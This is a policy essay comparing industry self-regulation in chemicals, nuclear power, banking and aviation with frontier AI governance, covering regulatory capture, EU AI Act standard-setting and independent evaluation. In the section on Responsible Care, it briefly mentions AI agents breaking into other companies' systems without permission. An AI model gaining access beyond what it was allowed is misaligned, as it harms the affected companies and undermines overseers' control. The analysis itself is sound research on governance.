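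The same companies did better on accidents than on pollution, probably because an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. If this is right, the companies' knowledge was useful for safety problems they already had strong reasons to solve, but much less useful to their neighbours.

The association later tried to fix the programme. In 2002 a spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. Critics had complained most about the lack of outside certification, which members had to obtain from 2005.

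Third-party certification seems to have changed very little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares emissions from 821 plants before and after certification began and finds no detectable effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also finds no detectable effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies may have missed a small effect, but an industry still can't assume that adding an outside certifier will fix a weak programme.

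### Nuclear operators and shared fate

American nuclear power is the best case for letting an industry police itself. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect its members. It isn't entirely clear whose idea this was. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the companies acted on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, they incorporated INPO before the panel released its final report, because they had realised that they could deal with regulators and problems at their plants better together than separately.

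INPO's defenders do cite the industry's knowledge. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered whether the oil industry should copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports the commission's view that a government body could never match private industry's depth of expertise and operational knowledge, in nuclear power or in oil. AI developers make a similar claim about themselves.

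INPO used that expertise very differently from Responsible Care. By the time of the spill, its teams were visiting each of 66 nuclear sites every two years for five- or six-week inspections, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. Slides by James Ellis, a former head of the institute, mention employees on loan from member companies and "peer evaluators", so people who run reactors help to judge other companies' reactors. The inspection reports are blunt and give each plant a numerical grade. The grades are confidential, but they influence what the plant pays for insurance. INPO also requires its members' chief executives to attend a meeting, where having the worst plant is uncomfortable.

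Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which drew on well over one hundred interviews, gave the first detailed account of how the nuclear power industry regulated itself through INPO. Rees judged safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident to have been appalling and found that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful in changing them. He could explain from the inside why managers took INPO seriously, but unlike the chemical studies, his had no similar group of plants outside the scheme to compare with its members. Everyone in the industry had lived through Three Mile Island, and the government's own regulation changed after it as well, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

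Rees's title refers to what made the arrangement work, which was that each company had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country. The Price-Anderson Act reinforced this by making reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any one of their plants. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is very hostile to the government's nuclear regulator, calls this cost sharing a "suicide pact" and argues that it is why the industry created INPO. He adds that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

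The companies also had little to lose by helping one another. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out that government regulation had reduced economic competition in the industry. A utility that taught a safer procedure to another utility two states away wasn't giving up customers.

Finally, INPO was backed by a state regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that the industry had not set up INPO to replace the NRC and that INPO had no legal authority over the companies. INPO could, however, tell the NRC what it had seen. According to King and Lenox, it had twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which then did its own inspection and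 in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, keeps its plant inspection reports secret. Managers may admit more to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, but the people who live near the plant can't read the reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) saw a related danger when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was considering which safety warnings to send out itself if INPO had already sent something similar. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own notices regardless, so that the public would have full access to information about possible safety problems, and the NRC accepted the recommendation.

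### Banks and their own estimates of risk

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people, such as its depositors. Regulators therefore set a capital requirement, which makes the bank fund part of its lending with its owners' money. That money absorbs the first losses if borrowers fail to repay. Banks generally want the requirement to be low, because owners' money is an expensive way to fund loans and a lower requirement lets them lend more.

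Under the first international agreement on bank capital rules, made in Basel in 1988, regulators sorted loans into a few broad categories and set a fixed capital requirement for each. A bank had to hold as much capital against a loan to a shaky company as against one to a safe company in the same category. Since the shaky company paid more interest, the rules gave the bank a reason to lend to it.

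The second agreement, Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, addressed this by using what the banks knew. A large bank could itself estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year, and a formula converted the estimate into a "risk weight". The capital the bank needed for a loan was the loan's size times the risk weight times a basic minimum of 8%.

Suppose a bank lends €1 million to a company without collateral. Under the fixed charges the risk weight is 100%, so the bank needs €1,000,000 × 100% × 8% = €80,000 in capital. The formula's standard assumptions are that the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default and that the loan lasts two and a half years. Under these assumptions, the requirement depends on the bank's estimate as follows.

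| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 115% | €92,000 |
| 1% | 92% | €74,000 |
| 0.5% | 70% | €56,000 |
| 0.1% | 30% | €24,000 |

If the bank's model puts the same borrower's chance of default at 0.5% instead of 1%, the bank needs about €18,000 less capital, a saving of roughly a quarter. That can support about another €330,000 of similar lending. The savings are proportionally largest for the safest companies, since halving the estimate from 2% to 1% saves only about a fifth.

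*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied what banks did with this freedom, using the German central bank's register of large business loans from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new approach, but they made about half of the loans.

Germany introduced the system in a way that made a good test possible. Supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new rules and some under the old. It had to estimate the chance of default for both, but the estimates affected how much capital it had to hold only under the new rules. Often two banks lent to the same company, one under each system. A company's chance of default doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so the two estimates should have been about the same.

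When new rules let banks use their own estimates of default risk to determine how much capital they needed, the banks underestimated the risk. Estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when they determined a bank's capital requirement, which reduced that requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. On average, banks gave borrowers under the new rules a 1.8% chance of defaulting, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. The same banks' estimates under the old rules were close to the actual default rate in the first year and slightly too high after that. Behn and colleagues calculated that with accurate estimates the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the loans under the new rules, 76% more than they had to hold.

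The banks did know their borrowers. The models that counted towards capital were better than the others at distinguishing companies that would default from those that wouldn't, as one would expect, since supervisors approved the best models first. But these models understated the overall level of risk. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer (8.8% on average, against 7.9%), which suggests that someone in the bank had a more realistic view of the danger. The understatement was worst where banks gained most from it, among those short of capital and for borrowers near the safe end of the scale.

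Behn and colleagues stress that they aren't alleging explicit manipulation or fraud. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new system, its estimate of the borrower's default risk didn't change significantly. But for loans made in the year after the reform, banks' estimates understated the 2010 default rate by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the year before it. People who choose a model's data and settings can arrive at convenient answers without intending to lie, particularly if nobody has much reason to question a low estimate.

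Supervisors were supposed to question the banks' models. A bank had to use a model for at least three years before it could be approved, and had to compare its predictions with actual results every year. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total, and it is very hard for an outsider to show that any one parameter was chosen to serve the bank. Banks understated risk less for the few borrowers with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors had another opinion to compare with the bank's, which supports this explanation.

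The study covers one country, business loans of at least €1.5 million, and a period that began with a financial crisis, but it cites three other papers that found the same pattern in different settings. The banks that used the new approach also expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the others, and Behn and colleagues didn't try to weigh the benefits of that credit against the danger of thinner protection. The next international agreement, Basel III, let banks keep using their models but limited how far the models could lower the requirement.

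### Boeing and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe. For decades, mostly for practical reasons, it has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told the Senate that doing everything itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year. The manufacturers' engineers also probably know their aircraft in more detail than a government inspector would. Airline travel became very safe under this system, so it is hard to argue that delegation was always reckless.

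Self-regulation failed badly with Boeing's 737 MAX. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases, software called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. The committee also found several occasions on which employees authorised to represent the FAA, but still paid by Boeing, learned of safety concerns and failed to pass them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported perceiving undue pressure.

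A panel of American and foreign aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about Boeing's MCAS software to assess the company's proposals independently. Boeing was partly responsible for this. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked.

The FAA made its own mistakes even when it had the facts. After the first 737 MAX crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could have around 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about four months after the first.

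Congress changed the system of delegation in December 2020 but didn't abolish it. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems like MCAS, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with delegated staff. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit of delegated staff in ways that made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still punish the unit's members, for example through their pay.

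### What separated INPO from the rest

All four industries had expertise, so it can't explain why one arrangement did better than the others. The difference seems to have been who judged whom. INPO sent people who understood reactors to examine plants that belonged to somebody else. Chemical companies assessed their own conduct, and so in effect did the banks. Boeing's delegates had a formal duty to the public but depended on Boeing for their careers.

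Self-regulation also depended on what the people judging a company could do about a bad result. In light of INPO's success, King and Lenox propose that self-regulation may need sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders". Among the failures, the chemical association had many informed members but was reluctant to punish any of them. Bank supervisors and the FAA had strong legal powers, including the power to reject a model or ground an aircraft, but they relied on the companies for much of what they knew. In nuclear power, INPO had the knowledge, the NRC had the power, and each knew that the other could act.

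In his later article for the Tuck School, King similarly writes that the better programmes are backed by the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaigners, assess compliance impartially, and provide a forum for revising the rules. The disappointing results of certification in the chemical industry suggest that impartial assessment doesn't achieve much by itself.

These cases are few, and the evidence that self-regulation worked in nuclear power is weaker than the evidence that it failed in chemicals and banking. Rees used interviews and safety indicators, while the chemical and banking studies compared thousands of plants or loans. Nuclear plants might have become safer anyway. The failures don't prove that governments should do everything themselves. Three Mile Island had a public regulator when its reactor melted down, and the crude bank rules that Basel II replaced had rewarded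 risky lending.

Some private rule-making works without any of this machinery. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, give the example of American railway companies, which agreed on time zones, track gauges and signals. Gillian Hadfield, who also proposed licensed private regulators for AI, thinks private bodies are good at this kind of technical coordination. Every railway gains when its trains can run on the next company's track, so it has no reason to sign the agreement and then quietly ignore it. An agreement among AI companies on how to describe a security flaw would work the same way. A safety rule that makes a company delay a profitable product is more like a capital requirement, because the company can gain by ignoring it.

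### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies. The *Oil & Gas Journal* doubted that INPO's methods would suit oil drilling, partly because that industry is so fragmented, whereas half a dozen AI companies could easily meet and keep track of one another. They also share a reputation to some extent. The *Deepwater Horizon* commission wrote that the oil industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on "its lowest-performing members", and a spectacular AI disaster would probably damage the whole AI industry in a similar way. The opinion piece in Live Science used Rees's phrase when it called AI companies hostages of one another.

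But AI companies aren't hostages of one another in the way nuclear operators were. No law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI, and a rival's disaster might even bring a careful company new customers as well as new regulation. Reactor owners also needed the government's permission to operate, while an American AI company generally needs nobody's permission to train or release a model. A government could change both the liability and the permission rules by law. Until one does, appeals to the companies' shared fate depend on how executives expect the public to react.

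Competition makes self-regulation harder for AI developers than it was for utilities. Utilities could open their plants to each other's engineers because they weren't really competitors. AI developers compete for customers, researchers and investment, and an inspector would need to see the information their competitors would most like to have, such as training methods and internal test results. The *Oil & Gas Journal* raised the same worry about proprietary information in drilling. It also warned that joint action by competing companies raises antitrust problems, and King and Lenox note that antitrust rules can limit the penalties an industry association imposes on its members. The body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to launch could therefore find it difficult to gain strong enforcement powers, even if its founders want them. It might begin with voluntary standards and no stated penalty,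 roughly as Responsible Care did.

A careless AI company could benefit from joining a standards body for the reason King and Lenox gave. If every developer belongs to the same body and publishes a safety framework, outsiders lose one way to tell careful companies from careless ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) names three difficulties with industry self-regulation: it attracts bad firms, members slacken after joining, and non-members enjoy the improved reputation without contributing. The last may be less serious in AI, because there are so few companies that everyone would notice which ones hadn't joined.

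Responsible Care's mixed record on harm also suggests what to expect from AI developers. They have strong reasons to prevent the theft of their models, which are their most valuable property. They also have good reasons to stop their agents from breaking into other companies, now that such incidents make headlines and bring official inquiries. In both cases, it is in their interest to use what they know to prevent harm, as it was for chemical companies with plant explosions. They have less reason to deal with harms that resemble pollution, which may include fraud and manipulation by people using AI. An epidemic that someone caused with a model's help would be a catastrophe, but it could be hard to trace to a company, and it would fall almost entirely on outsiders.

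The Basel rules are the closest precedent for safety frameworks. In both, a company estimates a danger, and its own estimate determines how much it must spend on protection. A bank that reports a lower chance of default needs less capital. A developer that judges its model to be below a threshold can avoid a delay, or avoid or postpone expensive safeguards. The German results suggest that developers' estimates would tend to understate the danger, even if everyone involved was honest and skilled, and that the bias would be strongest at companies under financial pressure and in borderline cases. Supervisors had to approve the banks' models in advance, and no American AI company has to have its estimates checked that thoroughly before relying on them.

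Developers don't always choose the convenient answer. Anthropic declared that its automated-research threshold had been met, which counts in its favour. But it had already dropped its general pledge to pause, which would have given that admission the most serious consequences for the company. Banks also gave fairly accurate estimates when their capital didn't depend on the answer.

Frontier AI's greatest disadvantage is probably in measurement. King and Lenox could discover that Responsible Care wasn't working because a federal agency had collected the same figures from members and non-members. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Behn and colleagues had access to a central bank's confidential register, and enough companies default every year to show whether a 1.8% default forecast was right. AI developers report different things in different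 formats, and they choose most of the tests. Some common figures would be fairly easy to collect, such as the number of times a company's agents gained access to a system without permission. But the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address have seldom or never happened. A developer could underestimate the chance of an engineered epidemic by a factor of three for years, and its record would look the same as that of a company whose estimate was correct.

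## How does reliance on industry experts bend the rules they help write?

Several frontier developers want governments to set the goals for AI safety while companies supply the knowledge of how to reach them. Officials would keep the legal power to decide, as German bank supervisors and American aviation regulators did. These officials could still end up serving the companies if nearly everything they know about AI comes from people the companies employ, fund or may one day hire.

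Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence produces policy that goes against the public interest. In expert capture, that influence comes from rule-makers' dependence on the regulated firms for knowledge and skilled people. Expert capture can happen without bribes or lies, which makes it hard to detect.

### What an industry wants from its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971, when many people assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He argued that industries want to use the state's power to compel, because a government can keep out new competitors or fix prices, which companies usually can't do for themselves. One of his examples was American aviation, where the federal board that licensed airlines had not let in a new major carrier since 1938. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his general conclusion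 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

On this theory, companies win because each has more at stake than any one customer. Suppose a rule that keeps out competitors costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and earns five companies $40 million each. No customer will spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save $2, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists.

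*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in early 2024, with specialists in American AI policy from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Stigler expected established firms to seek strict rules that would shut out their rivals, but only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

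Wei and colleagues therefore use a broader definition than Stigler's. Capture requires that industry influence on policymakers, through an identifiable mechanism, lead to a policy result against the public interest. Weak rules can qualify as well as strict ones. Interviewees named the following mechanisms most often.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | An example that interviewees gave |
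|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting regulation as a handicap in a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

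The counts show which channels the interviewees considered important after being shown a list, not how much any channel changed a law. The researchers did not choose interviewees at random, and they approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most interviewees did not believe US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. There was also very little regulation to capture, since no rules specific to general-purpose AI were in force yet.

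### Information

A company can mislead a regulator without saying anything false. In a hypothetical case, an official has to decide how often a model's filters may fail to block requests for help with weapons. The developer has tested the filters against ordinary users, who rarely get past them, and against skilled attackers, who often do. It sends her only the first set of results, and nobody asks for the second. She then writes a rule that looks strict but does little to stop the skilled attackers she was worried about.

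Interviewees described milder versions of this. They complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies publicised responsible uses of AI to make intervention seem unnecessary. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds". The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military has more figures and can always produce new ones. A British policy expert added that civil society groups lose their place in a debate once it becomes purely technical. Legislators can then spend months on how to measure a risk without discussing how much of it people should have to accept.

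Too much information can have a similar effect. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described this in a 2010 article on American rule-making. Federal agencies invite public comments on a draft rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they ignore an important one. A large company can send hundreds of pages of technical argument, all of which officials must read, while a charity with one lawyer can't follow the discussion. A 2006 study by Jason and Susan Yackee of more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments found that comments from business influenced the final rules and comments from others did not. Overload seems to have been a minor problem in AI so far, since only one of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed raised it.

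Agenda-setting happens before there is a draft to comment on. One think-tank executive told the researchers that voluntary schemes, such as Anthropic's scaling policy, in effect set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish a similar document, so the prediction was a good one. But that isn't enough to call the law captured by industry, because it turned a promise that a company could quietly drop into a legal duty, and nobody knows whether California would have passed something stricter if the companies had never written their own policies.

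### Status, jobs and computing power

In a 2013 essay, the law professor James Kwak tried to explain why American financial regulators had been so lenient with banks before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, look up to, or know socially. Kwak called this cultural capture. A regulator captured in this way doesn't feel that she is giving in to the banks, because she sincerely agrees with them.

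None of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that officials identified with the AI industry in this way. They were more concerned about the influence of status. One described executives who dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and who claim that real "builders" are not afraid of AI because they understand it. Here the argument from expertise works as social pressure, because few politicians want to look as if they don't understand the technology.

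Cultural capture is very hard to prove because an official may accept an executive's view either because the argument was good or because she admires him, and she would give the same explanation either way. Many of the interviewees thought there was little anyone could do about it.

There is better evidence of the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, went to work for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first AI forum that Schumer organised.

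Companies hire former officials partly because they know whom to call. The prospect of a job can also affect officials still in government. An official who hopes to work for a developer in two years has a reason not to make enemies there, even if nobody has offered her anything. Two of the interviewees said that the revolving door was not yet a serious problem in AI policy, and others expected it to become one once there were rules and companies wanted to hire the people who had written them.

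The usual remedy is to restrict what officials may do after they leave, but governments do not always check that they comply. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reviewed the policies of 15 EU agencies, none of them chosen for their work on AI. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that only four monitored whether former staff kept to the restrictions. Strict limits on moving in and out of industry also make it harder for governments to recruit people who understand AI.

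An official who distrusts a company's account might turn to a university for a second opinion, but academics who study the largest models often need money or computing power from the same companies. One interviewee said that this steers them towards research that is useful to whoever owns the computers. Companies can also fund academics who already agree with them, which tilts the overall body of published work even if each researcher is honest. An AI ethics researcher recalled standing at a conference with a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. The researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had. Organisations that evaluate AI models also have staff links with the companies.

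Wei and colleagues see more expertise outside the industry as an urgent remedy. They want government and civil society to have the money and staff to judge AI for themselves, and they want independent funding for the academics and auditors whom officials consult. Companies have sometimes offered to pay for technical staff in Congress, but the expertise this adds isn't independent. The former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise makes offices somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That might be because experts spot unworkable ideas or because these experts share the industry's outlook. An outsider would have trouble telling which.

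### Büthe and Mattli on technical standards

Much of the detail in modern regulation comes from private standards bodies, where engineers and other specialists agree on specifications. For their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied three international bodies, two that set product standards and one that sets accounting standards. They also surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about their experience of the standard-setting process.

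Büthe and Mattli found that standards bodies' decisions have winners and losers, although the bodies usually present them as purely technical. A company whose product already meets a new standard pays nothing, while its competitor may have to redesign a factory. Once everyone accepts one body as the place where the standard will be made, these companies compete inside it.

Technical skill alone did not decide who won in international standard-setting. Companies also needed effective representation and early notice of proposals, because a draft becomes harder to change with every meeting. In product standards, this favoured Europeans. Their countries typically had a single national standards body, which passed on news from the international level and took back an agreed national position. The United States had hundreds of competing standards organisations, and American companies often learned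 of a proposal too late to influence it, although many were as technically capable as any in the world.

In Büthe and Mattli's account, a company's influence over rules can depend as much on the position of the organisation that represents it as on what the company knows. This is a problem for the argument from expertise, which assumes that a say in the rules comes from knowledge. People with relevant knowledge but no organisation to represent them, such as patients or job applicants, are likely to have the least influence.

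### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The EU's AI Act is the most important current test of this arrangement. Its strictest ordinary requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses claims for public benefits or helps to police borders. The Act states these requirements in general terms. For instance, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable". The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed standards. A company that follows these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities assume it has complied with the law. A standard has this effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

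The standards are not mainly about frontier models, which the EU covers in a separate code of practice. But they separate ends from means much as OpenAI and others propose for frontier AI, and the separation is no clearer here, because European legislators left much of the judgement about which risks are acceptable to a committee called JTC 21.

Critics often say that over half of this committee represents companies. The figure comes from *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, so the group searched social media and other sources and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

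Whether companies hold a majority depends on how consultants are counted. Companies alone made up 38% of the people found, and the total passes half only if at least 18 of the 24 consultants count as company representatives. The sample is also incomplete, since ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee's membership at more than 300. If it is about 300, the true share of companies and consultancies could be between 26% and 78%, depending on who the unidentified members are. Consultants may also be overrepresented, because the sample relies on people who mention their committee work online, and consultants have good reason to advertise theirs. These qualifications tend to disappear when others repeat the figure. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference abstract, says only that over half of the members represent corporate interests.

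The European Commission disputed the claim in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But the reply doesn't give the number of respondents, and the results are on a platform that only members and a few officials can open. A year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority, but it now said it had no official statistics. Even Commission officials can't settle the matter from the membership list, which shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

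How the committee works may matter more than who sits on it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and so place staff in several delegations. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Consultants don't have to say publicly who is paying them. When drafting begins and there may be no text yet, a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point. The company will find the finished standard easier to meet if much of its policy survives.

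Other interests also take part. A body that represents small businesses leads the working group for several of the main standards, including the one on risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation runs a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The EU pays for part of this participation. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards, including AI.

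The Commission has also rejected an international standard that would have suited large companies. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards as close as possible to international ones. ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for quality management, but the Commission turned it down, partly because it defines "risk" differently from the AI Act. In the international standard, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which companies usually assess against their own objectives. In the Act, it is the probability and severity of harm. A company that feared only fines and bad publicity could therefore manage risk very well by the standard's definition while neglecting the harms the Act covers. The choice of definition would have decided whose losses counted, and some officials knew the law well enough to notice.

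### Why the standards are late, and who fills the gap

CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, and the simplest explanation is that they had too much to do. According to the newsletter adamleonsmith, the causes were the complexity of the standards, limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the subject matter was also new. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with things like the flammability of toys, and the EU had never before used them to show compliance with fundamental rights. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their scope and level of detail.

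Companies may have made the delay worse, but there is little evidence of it. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that some companies were deliberately slowing the work of standards bodies.

The attempt to catch up may have helped insiders more than the delay did. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, where anyone can comment on the draft, and then a formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that they would skip the vote on the AI standards whenever the enquiry had a positive outcome, and that the committee would then deal with the comments in the next version. Someone who first saw the draft at the enquiry could therefore make a good objection and still see the standard published unchanged. The law firm CMS reports that a smaller group was also to finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned that these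 measures could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC called the change exceptional and temporary, but it still increased the advantage of early involvement, which Büthe and Mattli had found so important.

Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records the adoption of the quality management standard on 12 July 2026. Most of the other standards are still unfinished, and the EU has postponed the duties they support until December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission can write its own specifications, but said in February that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

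In the meantime, AI companies are deciding for themselves what compliance means. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how this could affect the law. For example, a government agency might use AI to look for benefit fraud when no standard limits how many innocent people the system may flag. The agency or its supplier writes a document explaining why its error rate is adequate. If a wrongly accused person goes to court, the judge may start from that document because it is the most detailed account of adequacy available. A supplier that wrote the document would then have come close to writing the rule, though no legislature gave it that job.

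The danger exists even when no company is involved. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and no external standard would have forced it to stop. Just Security's argument applies most strongly where legal duties are already in force. In Europe, the postponement has given the committee time to finish, but by then companies will have built their systems around their own definitions and will probably say changing them is too expensive.

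### When is influence capture?

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission told the Ombudsman that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge that the work requires. This is probably correct, and it is a strong practical argument for industry participation. It also shows how much the EU depends on industry, since the EU has set aside its normal safeguard against biased advice because it needs the people whom the safeguard would exclude.

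That reply doesn't justify secrecy, because a committee can include people with conflicts of interest and still tell the public who employs them. The Commission objected that it would have to assess how publishing the committee's membership or documents would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, indicates that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied.

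A second defence is that critics infer capture merely from contact between companies and rule-makers. Wei and colleagues hold that even constant lobbying is capture only if the result is bad for the public and the companies' influence caused it. By that standard, nobody has shown that European AI standards are captured, and the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is some evidence that they aren't.

But this standard of proof is hard to meet. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they got 14 different goals, so people who agree about the facts may still disagree about whether a rule is bad for the public. It can also take expert knowledge to see that a rule is weaker than it needed to be, and officials depend on the industry for that knowledge. Capture by experts is therefore unusually difficult to prove in the cases where it is most likely. It would be reasonable to demand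 proof of capture before overturning a rule, but much less evidence before requiring consultants to name their clients.

Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the leading American developers a cartel, competes with them. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some such complaints, citing a 2021 study of Boston's taxi and ride-hailing trade, where the claim that the industry had captured its regulators helped to justify deregulation. Companies may also have less interest in shutting out rivals than Stigler's theory implies. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that would protect them from competition. The paper adds that an AI regulator would also face pressure from lawyers, teachers, the media and other groups whose livelihoods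 AI threatens.

Dickinson argues that, because of the risk of capture, legislatures should mostly avoid writing rules for AI and let courts apply general laws, such as those on negligence and fraud. Judges are harder to lobby than legislators, and general laws don't become outdated with each new model. However, a judge deciding whether an AI company took reasonable care still has to find out what precautions were possible. Without a public standard, she will learn this from expert witnesses, many of whom the industry has employed or funded, and from documents the company wrote about itself.

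## What makes outside checking independent, and do the AI companies' arrangements provide it?

To decide whether an AI company took reasonable care, a judge needs someone other than the company to check its account. By the autumn of 2026 the leading developers had accepted outside checking in principle, and several had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Months of argument followed over what the evaluators could see, who would choose them and who would decide what they published. Those terms largely determine whether an evaluator's report is better evidence than the company's own.

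### The parts of independent challenge

American bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem. The people who build a bank's risk models are badly placed to find the models' faults. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed.

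They wrote that effective challenge depends on competence, incentives and influence. Challengers need enough skill to understand the model. They should gain nothing by approving it, which is easier if they work apart from its builders. They also need enough authority or standing in the bank to get their findings acted on.

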